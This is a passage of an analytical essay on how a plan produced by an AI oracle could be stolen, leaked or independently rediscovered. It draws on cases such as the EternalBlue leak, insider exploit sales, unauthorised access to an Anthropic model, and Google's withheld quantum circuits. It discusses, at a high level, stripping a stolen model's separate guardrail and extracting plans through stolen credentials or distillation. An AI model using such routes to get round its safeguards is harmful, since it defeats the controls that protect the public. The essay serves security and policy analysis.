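*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging when published research helps attackers more than defenders. The framework is for AI researchers deciding what to publish, but most of it also applies to theft.

How much attackers gain from the knowledge depends on whether they would have discovered it themselves or got it from one another anyway. It also depends on whether they can understand and apply it, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call "sufficiency". Some texts contain everything a reader needs, while others are useless without large investments and further knowledge. Tacit knowledge falls under this factor in their framework. They add that some defensive knowledge also helps attackers. For example, people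 may learn how to avoid a detector from its design.

Defenders benefit from published research if it tells them something new that they can use. The benefit is larger if publication brings more people to work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if it can spread easily. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Nuclear engineering does not meet them because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

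A theft is worse than publication in one respect, because the thief gets the knowledge and the potential victims do not. Software companies that have never seen a stolen exploit cannot repair the flaw it uses. The plan's owners could warn these companies, but the owners might not know about the theft, and a warning could ruin the plan.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published knowledge most benefits people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are capable enough to apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge. Even very capable people gain from reading about a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made, and beginners gain from results that take hardly any skill to apply, such as some ready-made exploits.

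An oracle's plan could widen the zone in both directions. If nobody else could have devised the plan, even the strongest rival laboratory would benefit from stealing it. If the oracle also explained the plan clearly enough for inexperienced people to follow, much weaker groups would benefit too. For the atomic bomb, the Soviet physicists were near the top of the zone, while Pakistan in 1982 may have been below it. If a plan were both easy and entirely original, almost everyone with the necessary equipment would be in the zone.

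Different parts of a plan may also help different thieves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a scientific insight is most useful to experts who had almost reached it, while code helps people who could not have written it. A rival laboratory might therefore be able to carry out the plan from a page of general explanation, without the detailed instructions.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much an AI's written advice helps people who have never done the work, which historical cases cannot show. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the main laboratory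 skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone received safety training, a short course on using AI and access to a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

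The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest advantage was in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. Among people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate for 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that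 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect, or even made success slightly less likely, but it is unlikely to have made success three times as likely.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out much of what a real project would require, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025.

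The reasons people failed tell us more about stolen plans than the overall result does. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and the researchers suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. A thief with an honest oracle's plan would have correct instructions from the start, so the trial probably underestimates how much the plan would help. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Some skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading, even if the text is accurate.

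In the group without AI, five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet, and more than half of the group grew cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. A barrier that stops 93 per cent of beginners offers less protection against an organisation that can recruit a hundred and keep the few who succeed.

### The authors are beginners too

Tacit knowledge protects a plan only if its owners have it and the thief doesn't. American weapons designers had years of experience that Soviet scientists lacked. The owners of an oracle would have no such advantage with a technology that nobody had ever built, because they would be learning from the text just as a thief would.

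They would therefore want a plan that explains what experts normally leave unsaid. A system that drafts many plans and chooses the one most likely to succeed would favour such explanations without anyone asking for them. If the people carrying out the plan have no experience, a draft that depends on it will probably fail, and should score lower than one that describes every step or replaces a difficult skill with a machine.

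Machines have often replaced specialist skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. An oracle could design equally convenient equipment from the start. Any instruction or machine that made up for the authors' inexperience would also make up for a thief's.

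The authors might still have other advantages. Dennis notes that the designers of the first atomic bomb had never built one either, but they could draw on a great deal of experience in physics, chemistry, metallurgy and electronics. Many of the American physicists had built their own radios as a hobby. A plan written for a national laboratory could assume this kind of background and explain only what was new. Another national laboratory could follow it, but a small criminal group could not. The argument from the authors' inexperience therefore applies to thieves who resemble the authors. Rival AI projects and the governments behind them resemble the authors most, and they also have the strongest reasons to steal the plan.

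Some knowledge may also be impossible to write down. In one process for making weapon parts, workers had to judge from a slight change in a metal's shine when its surface was clean. Engineers tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye, according to MacKenzie. An oracle might invent a better instrument. If it couldn't, its operators would have to practise, which would give them a lead over anyone who stole the plan later, but not over a thief who copied it on the day the oracle wrote it and started practising at the same time.

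The project that runs the oracle can consult it again whenever a step fails, which is its most lasting advantage over a thief. A thief would have to solve the problem some other way, perhaps with another AI. A rival AI project would already have a powerful model, and helping people follow a correct plan is easier than inventing one.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that such help would be enough. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she argues that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier to biological weapons because people need new expertise to solve the problems the tools create. The laboratory trial gives this some support, at least for beginners using 2025 models. An experienced engineer could recognise bad advice and ask better questions, so AI would probably be more useful to a thief who already employed experts.

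### Which thieves could use which plans

Software depends least on tacit knowledge. A copied exploit contains the same instructions as the original, and a computer runs them the same way for anyone. The thief can test it on a spare machine within minutes, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to find out whether its copy of the bomb worked. The thief must still reach the target, and the exploit may fail if the target runs a different version of the software or its owner has fixed the flaw. These are much smaller obstacles than building a factory, and leaked exploits have already caused great damage. Some other software plans are harder to use because they need a quantum computer or thousands of AI chips.

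A plan for self-copying machines would be hard to carry out at first and easy later. Building the first machine might require the best laboratory in the world, but the machine would then copy itself. A thief could steal a copy instead of learning to build one, so tacit knowledge would protect the plan only until somebody had carried it out.

The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of thief could do with a complete and correct plan.

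| Thief | Could use quickly | Would find slow or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small criminal group | Ready-made exploits, and persuasion methods on a small scale | Anything that needs a factory, a quantum computer or thousands of chips |
| A rival AI company | Exploits, large persuasion campaigns, and methods for training or aligning AI | New manufacturing technology, unless it can hire the engineers and buy the equipment |
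| A large state | All of these, and a break of cryptography if it has the right computer | New manufacturing technology, which could take years, and any treaty that other states refuse to sign |

Small groups are therefore a danger mainly when the plan contains working code, or when the oracle has made a physical technology very easy to use. A large state could eventually carry out almost any plan, and the Soviet project shows how many people a government will put to work when it thinks a rival has a decisive weapon. The difficulty of a physical plan mostly just delays a state. Suppose the owners need two years to stop every rival project, and a state that copied the plan on the first day needs four. The owners would finish first, but two years later the state could have the same technology and use it however it liked, unless the owners had found a way to prevent that too.

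## How would a plan get out?

Someone could steal the file that contains a pivotal plan, pay a person who has read it, or watch the plan's owners carry it out. An employee could put the file on a public server by mistake. Hacking tools and AI companies' secrets have leaked in most of these ways. Hacking tools are the closest existing thing to a plan that works for whoever copies it.

### A plan is much smaller than a model

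A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up a lot of storage, which helps protect them from theft. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. If a data centre let only 10 gigabytes a day out to unapproved destinations, sending the whole model would take 100 days, and somebody might notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers can weaken this protection by compressing the weights.

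A 500-page plan would take up about one megabyte as plain text, which the same limit would let through in about nine seconds. Engineering drawings and code might bring it to a gigabyte, which would take less than two and a half hours. A limit low enough to stop the plan would also stop ordinary office work. Even then, an employee could photograph the pages or, if the central idea is simple, remember it.

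The oracle's records might be as useful to a thief as the finished plan. A system that drafts several candidates and picks the best would leave many rejected plans in its records. Some would have scored badly because they hurt bystanders, but a thief might not care about that. The owners would have to guard or destroy those drafts too.

### The tools the NSA lost

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction a collection of hacking tools. The tools came from what security researchers call the Equation Group, a team of hackers they believe is part of the US National Security Agency. The Shadow Brokers released more tools over the following months, including a large final batch in April 2017. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec, ranks the Equation Group among the most technically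 skilled espionage groups, so an AI company could hardly count on keeping its own secrets better.

The April batch included EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. On 12 May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the effect on England's National Health Service, which was not a specific target. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them, and many of the others shut down their own systems as a precaution. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and hospitals in five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. A security researcher limited the damage by finding and activating a kill switch that evening.

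The NotPetya attack, which also used EternalBlue, followed in June. The US government later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates that NotPetya cost up to $10 billion worldwide. Many of the victims were American organisations, so a tool apparently built by American spies had helped a rival state harm American companies.

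Defenders had an unusually good chance to prepare in this case. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, dates Microsoft's first fixes for the leaked tools to 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers' final release. The group had published a list of its files in January, which may have given Microsoft some warning. The NHS's IT body sent urgent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix. Even so, every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The owners of a pivotal plan would have chosen it because capable opponents could not easily block it, so the victims of a leak might have no fix to install.

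### People who sell what they know

Someone with access to the plan could sell it. Peter Williams was the general manager of an American defence contractor that made hacking tools for the US government and selected allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The deals were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and his employer lost $35 million. A judge sent him to prison in February 2026.

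Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s (Uren 2025), the kind of background that employers in secret work look for. His contracts with the broker also provided for regular payments for continued support. A thief who bought a pivotal plan from one of its holders could pay for the holder's help in the same way and so gain some of the tacit knowledge that the text leaves out.

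Stolen tools can pass from one user to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how a kit of 23 iPhone exploits passed through three sets of users in a year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company used it in highly targeted operations. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who opened their fake financial websites on a vulnerable iPhone. The kit did not work on phones with up-to-date software, which limited the harm. Google's researchers could not tell how it had spread, but they suspect a market in second-hand exploits.

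Franceschi-Bicchierai's *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools* (2026) reported that the contractor L3Harris had probably designed the kit for Western spies. Two former employees said the division where Williams had worked developed at least part of it. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, mentions speculation, still unproven, that the United States lost control of the kit through an employee's sale to Russia. The kit came with extensive documentation in fluent English, which would have made it easier for strangers to use. An oracle that wrote a plan for inexperienced readers would presumably document it at least as well.

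AI companies have had similar trouble with their staff. In 2024 the US government indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Accidents and contractors

Some secrets leak by accident. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in its website's publishing system open to anyone who knew how to request them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it as private. The files included details of a private retreat for chief executives and drafts about an unreleased model, which Anthropic called the most capable it had trained. Anthropic secured the files after Fortune magazine told it about them,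 and blamed human error. It said the material did not involve its AI systems or security architecture.

A pivotal plan could leak through the summaries, slides and budget requests that people write while working on it. The plan's owners would presumably not publish the plan itself, but these related documents could end up in systems that nobody considers sensitive. Nolan adds that AI coding tools make it much easier to search public servers for such files, so an exposed document is now more likely to be found.

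A month later, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. They were still using it when Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April. They had not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no indication that its own systems were affected.

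Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from an earlier leak of information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training services. Each leak looks fairly minor on its own. An oracle's owners would have to worry about the security of every supplier that knew how their systems were organised, even those that had never heard of the plan.

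### Copying the oracle

Someone who could use the oracle could ask for the plan again instead of stealing it. There appears to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights in 2026. The Mythos group was only able to use a model, but that could be enough to get a plan, since a single long answer might contain all of it. If the operators programmed the system to refuse such requests from everyone except a few holders, an intruder would need a holder's credentials.

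Stealing the weights would be harder and would give a thief much more. The Scientist AI's guardrail is a separate check on the predictor's answers, so a thief who ran a copy on other computers could leave the guardrail out. The thief could then ask the oracle how to carry out the plan with different equipment or how to stop the original owners. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the oracle, but a rival AI company or a large state would have it.

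A rival might also imitate the oracle without access to its weights, through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies had sent millions of requests through many accounts and platforms. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this, and China rejected the accusations, according to the Associated Press (2026).

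Distillation would be a poor way to get one specific plan. It takes many answers, and an oracle that served only a few people would not give a rival enough of them. The public version that Fornasiere and colleagues describe would be more exposed, because anyone could send it factual questions. An imitation trained on those answers might be good at similar questions but bad at planning something new. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability a distillation campaign transfers, and that the amount probably varies by ability and by the company doing the copying.

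An imitation might also lose the oracle's honesty. LawZero's proofs apply to a predictor trained in a particular way and would not automatically apply to a different model that had learned to produce similar answers. A rival could therefore end up with a system that can write an ambitious plan but that the rival has less reason to trust. That might deter a cautious government more than it would deter a company losing a close race.

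### Learning the plan by watching it work

Carrying out some plans reveals them to the target. A cyberattack sends code to the target's computers, and the target may be recording what arrives. At least two Chinese hacking groups had Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, and one or both probably captured them this way.

Symantec found that one of these groups, which it calls Buckeye, had used a version of an Equation Group tool against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The Shadow Brokers did not publish the tool until the following year, and Buckeye's version worked on newer versions of Windows than theirs did. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from recorded network traffic, perhaps after observing an attack. It considered a badly secured server or a disloyal insider less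 likely, but could not rule them out.

Buckeye improved the tool it had copied by combining it with a zero-day of its own, which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. The group seemed to stop work in mid-2017, and the United States charged three alleged members that November. But prosecuting them could not remove copies that other people may already have had, and somebody went on using the tools until at least September 2018.

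Itkin and Cohen describe the second case, in which a Chinese group known as APT31 copied an Equation Group exploit for another flaw in Windows. The Equation Group had the exploit by 2013. APT31 made its own version, which the researchers call Jian, in 2014 and was using it by 2015. Jian went undetected until early 2017, when the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and reported it to Microsoft. This suggests that APT31 had used it against an American target. Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31, and nobody publicly identified the American original until 2021.

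Itkin and Cohen are confident that APT31 had the original files, because the two versions share arbitrary details unrelated to the flaw. They suggest three ways the group could have got them. The Americans could have put the files within the group's reach by using them in an operation, either against a Chinese target or on a third party's network that the group was also watching. Or the group could have taken them by attacking the Equation Group's own systems.

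APT31's programmers do not seem to have fully understood what they had copied. They kept code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw, and one of their notes in the program describes the wrong kind of error. The captured exploit still worked against new targets, which supports the view that software needs little tacit knowledge.

A cyberattack on rival AI projects would deliver its code to some of the people best able to analyse it. If the attack disabled every project at once, those people might have no working computers to study it with. If it took months, the later targets would have time to learn from the earlier ones. Any other organisation that recorded the attack could keep a copy even if all the AI projects were disabled.

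If a plan relied on a factory, a foreign government that photographed it from above would learn its size and perhaps what it consumed, but little about the process inside. It could learn more by getting hold of the product and taking it apart. A mass persuasion campaign must show its messages to the public to have any effect, so observers could copy the successful ones straight away, even if they could not tell how the oracle had arrived at them.

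### How likely is a leak?

The number of people who know the plan affects most of these risks. Suppose each holder has the same small chance *r* of leaking the plan in any year, and that one holder's behaviour doesn't affect another's. With *n* holders over *t* years, the expected number of leaks is *rnt*, and the probability of at least one is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*rnt*).

The term exp(−*rnt*) is the chance that nobody leaks the plan. If *r* is 0.2 per cent, meaning one leak a year for every 500 holders, then the chance of a leak within five years is about 39 per cent with fifty holders and over 99 per cent with five hundred. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the leak rate for a document like a pivotal plan.

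The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate such rates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), using a similar formula and working backwards from conspiracies that had come to light. These included PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. For PRISM, Grimes assumed that about 30,000 people had kept the secret for six years, which gave a rate of about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case, with about 500 people over a similar period, gave a rate about sixty times higher.

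Grimes then applied the lowest rate to four popular conspiracy theories. If NASA had faked the Moon landings and all of its roughly 411,000 workers had known, the truth would very probably have come out within 3.7 years. Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* lists the other results, which include 3.2 years for a hidden cure for cancer and between 3.7 and 26.8 years for a climate change hoax, depending on who knew. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable.

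That conclusion sounds stronger than his numbers support. At his lowest rate, a group of a thousand people would have only about a 4 per cent chance of leaking a secret within ten years. The table uses the simple formula above to show how much the chance of a leak within five years depends on the rate.

| Yearly leak rate per person | 50 holders | 500 holders | 5,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
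| 0.025% (his highest estimate) | 6% | 46% | Over 99% |
| 0.2% (illustrative) | 39% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Critics have found serious problems with these estimates. Grimes could study only conspiracies that failed, and nobody knows how many succeeded, so his rates may be too high. He may also have counted far too many conspirators, which would make his rates too low. Most of the NSA's staff probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 of the 30,000 did, the rate for those who knew would be a hundred times higher, or about 0.04 per cent. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since its researchers published their findings in medical journals.

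His formula also has a flaw. When the number of conspirators falls as they die, the formula can give a falling probability that the secret has already come out, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. The simple formula avoids this error when the number of holders is constant. When that number changes, the total number of person-years should replace *nt*.

Even a sound estimate based on exposed conspiracies would be an unreliable guide to whether a pivotal plan would leak. Snowden wanted the public to know about PRISM, but someone who sold a plan to a foreign government would want to keep the sale secret. Williams sold exploits for three years, and if investigators had never caught him, his case would not appear in any count of leaks. People who held a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe might have less reason to become whistleblowers than people who discover a crime.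 But a rival state might pay billions for the plan, and foreign intelligence services would work hard to recruit or blackmail its holders.

The formula also leaves out theft that doesn't depend on a holder's disloyalty, such as hacking. If hackers have a 5 per cent chance each year of getting the file, however many people hold it, the risk from hacking over five years is about 23 per cent. Reducing the number of holders from fifty to five would greatly reduce the danger from insiders but would not change this risk.

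### The people who carry out the plan

Owners who only wanted to store a pivotal plan could restrict it to ten people. At the illustrative rate of 0.2 per cent per person per year, the annual chance of a leak would be about 2 per cent. To use the plan, they would have to tell others, such as engineers, suppliers, officials and perhaps soldiers. If 2,000 people knew the plan, the same rate would produce an average of four leaks a year.

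Hiring fewer people doesn't reduce the risk of a leak if the work takes proportionately longer. The risk depends on the number of people who know the plan multiplied by how long they work on it, so a project that needs 1,000 person-years of work has an 86 per cent chance of a leak whether 100 people do it in ten years or 1,000 people do it in one. The larger team is still better because it gives a thief less time to catch up.

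These figures assume that everyone on the project knows the whole plan, but most workers would not need to. Somebody who makes one component can't sell the design of the others. Many people at wartime Los Alamos knew only their own part of the work. A leak of one part can still matter if it contains the insight that a rival laboratory was missing.

Some plans would involve far more people than others. A new manufacturing technology might take thousands of engineers and builders, so somebody would probably leak at least part of it, but a thief would then need thousands of people too in order to use it. A handful of programmers might carry out a cyberattack, and they could keep it secret much more easily until they used it. After that, every target they attacked might have a copy of the code.

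## How soon would others find the same thing themselves?

Even if nobody leaked or stole a pivotal plan, another group might work it out independently. Security measures can't prevent this, and the plan's owners might never learn that it had happened. Outsiders have taken from a few days to sixteen years to find what someone else was keeping secret. In 2026 Google provided an unusually clear test when it announced a discovery, offered proof that it was real and refused to say how it worked.

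### Google's withheld circuits

On 31 March 2026 Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum computing laboratory, announced a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and a great deal of internet traffic. Each user has a private key, a secret number *k*. The public key is *kP*, the result of adding a fixed point *P* on a curve to itself *k* times. An ordinary computer can easily calculate *kP* from *k*, but would take far too long to find *k* from *kP*. A big enough quantum computer could do it by running an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one that big yet.

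*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives the resource requirements of two new circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needed 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million gates. The best earlier design by gate count needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Google estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. An earlier estimate was about 9 million physical qubits.

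Google's researchers had previously published such circuits in full, including the best ones for breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. This time they published only the computing resources the circuits would need. They wanted to show how urgent the switch to post-quantum cryptography was, but feared that the details would help attackers. Someone who finds a software flaw usually gives the supplier a few months to fix it before publishing, and Babbush and colleagues argued that a weakness this hard to fix justified withholding the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026) said in Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the team had consulted the US government, and they urged other researchers to do the same.

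But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an unsupported claim could do damage even if it was false. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people check that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. The statement was that Google had a circuit of a certain size that could add two points on Bitcoin's curve, the step that accounts for most of the attack's cost. Google produced the proof as follows:

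1. It published a hash of the circuit, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the circuit.
2. It wrote a public program that took the secret circuit as input and used the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 test sums. This stopped Google from choosing sums that its circuit happened to get right.
3. The program simulated the circuit on every sum and counted its qubits and gates. It would have stopped if any answer had been wrong or any count had exceeded the stated limit.
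4. Other software turned the record of this run into a short proof that the program had finished successfully on a circuit with the published hash.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. A circuit that got more than 1 per cent of sums wrong would have had less than a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of passing all the tests, and Shor's algorithm tolerates errors below that level. The full attack needs 28 of these additions, each with about 200,000 extra gates for looking up values in a table. For the circuit with fewer qubits, which used at most 2.7 million gates per addition, that gives

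28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million,

which is within the 90 million that Google announced. The proof hides how the gates fit together. It reveals the size of the circuit, two features of its general approach that experts would have guessed, and the fact that Google has it.

Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to show a circuit with fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates at all. Google's software accepted it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company forged the proof by exploiting mistakes in the program that tested the circuits. One mistake let the company's researcher, Keegan Ryan, label gates so that the program carried them out without counting them. Another let him erase data in a way that no quantum computer could. His circuit really used almost 6 million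 Toffoli gates.

Google corrected the program, and its scientific claims stood, because the forgery did not show that Google's own circuits were fake. But a zero-knowledge proof is only as trustworthy as the software behind it, so someone might be able to bluff about having a pivotal plan by forging a proof in the same way.

### Why the secret lasted two months

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits about as good as Google's, along with their code. The table compares circuits for a single point addition.

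| Circuit | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's version with fewer qubits | March, without the design | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher's equivalent | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Best circuit from a public contest, adapted for the full attack | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher (2026) took the main idea of *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* from an earlier paper by members of Google's own team. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, wrote in a blog post the same day, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and had meant to publish it. Others questioned whether publishing was wise, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. The team did not expect the improvement to stay secret through the year.

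Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of adding two points. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a way to multiply using less memory, in a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm. Anyone who read both papers could combine them. Gidney concluded that keeping one secret requires keeping others, because circuits for different purposes share components.

He also thought the secret would have failed even without that paper. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also helps researchers, who no longer have to worry that they are wasting their time. The proof also made it clear to everyone whom to threaten for the details. He now believes Google should simply publish such results.

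Justin Drake, another of the paper's authors, expects the opposite. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"* quotes him as saying that people should assume the best algorithms will go unpublished from now on, and that a sudden silence in academic journals would be a sign of this.

The timing suggests the announcement mattered. Nobody published a similar circuit in the roughly ten months between Gidney's discovery and the announcement, but someone did two months after it. However, the paper containing the main idea had come out only four months before the announcement, so Schrottenloher might have made the connection soon anyway. Others may also have found the circuits earlier and kept quiet.

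Improvements came quickly once the idea was public. Shortly before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the company Eigen Labs had started an open contest to design better circuits. More than a hundred people took part, with AI agents doing much of the work. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late July the entrants had cut the contest's score, qubits multiplied by gates, by 86 per cent from its starting value. Their best circuit for the full attack used fewer qubits and gates than Google's, but people count and test them differently, so a strict comparison isn't possible. A follow-up by the same team, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), tested three circuits on 100,000 new inputs and reached a similar result. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cited designs for the whole attack with 25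 to 28 million gates, well under half of Google's lowest figure.

The AI agents did not find the main idea themselves. Long and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had connected the earlier multiplication paper with this problem before Schrottenloher did. The contest was then only days old and had few entrants, so this is weak evidence about what agents can do. Still, the contest suggests that an outsider who learned the central idea of a pivotal plan could use AI to fill in many of the details.

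### Older secrets

Rediscovery can also happen without any announcement. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, but he could not find a practical method. Three years later a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem and solved it, by his own account, in about half an hour. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered essentially the same method in the United States in 1977, and it became known as RSA. Another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, had devised a second method in 1974, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it.

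GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997, so the Americans got no hint from it that a solution existed. They found each practical method two to four years after GCHQ did. Cocks, however, knew that Ellis had shown a solution was possible.

Differential cryptanalysis took much longer to rediscover. This is a way of attacking a cipher by encrypting pairs of slightly different messages and comparing the results. IBM's designers knew about it by 1974, while developing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government later adopted. The National Security Agency knew about it too, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Shamir presented the technique publicly in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that publishing the reasons for the cipher's design would have revealed a powerful attack on many other ciphers.

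The secret probably lasted about sixteen years because few people outside governments were studying how to break ciphers in the 1970s. Even so, the cipher itself contained a clue. Biham and Shamir noticed that it resisted their attack surprisingly well, as if somebody had designed it to.

These cases might make rediscovery look more certain than it is. Historians know about them because someone found the secret again or a government released it. A discovery that nobody else has made may still be secret, and so missing from the historical record.

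Nuclear weapons show how much easier the work becomes once people know that success is possible. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, asking young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work. The physicists never built it, so they avoided most of the engineering that had delayed the Soviet Union. When they needed to run an experiment, they described it to the laboratory's specialists, who estimated the result. They also knew from the start that such a bomb could work.

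The rest of the world learned that an atomic bomb could work when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Captured German physicists heard the news at Farm Hall, a country house in England where British intelligence was secretly recording them. Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's nuclear project, at first refused to believe it and gave a badly mistaken account of how such a bomb would work. About a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture that was roughly right. He had years of relevant experience, but his only new data was the news that the Americans had succeeded.

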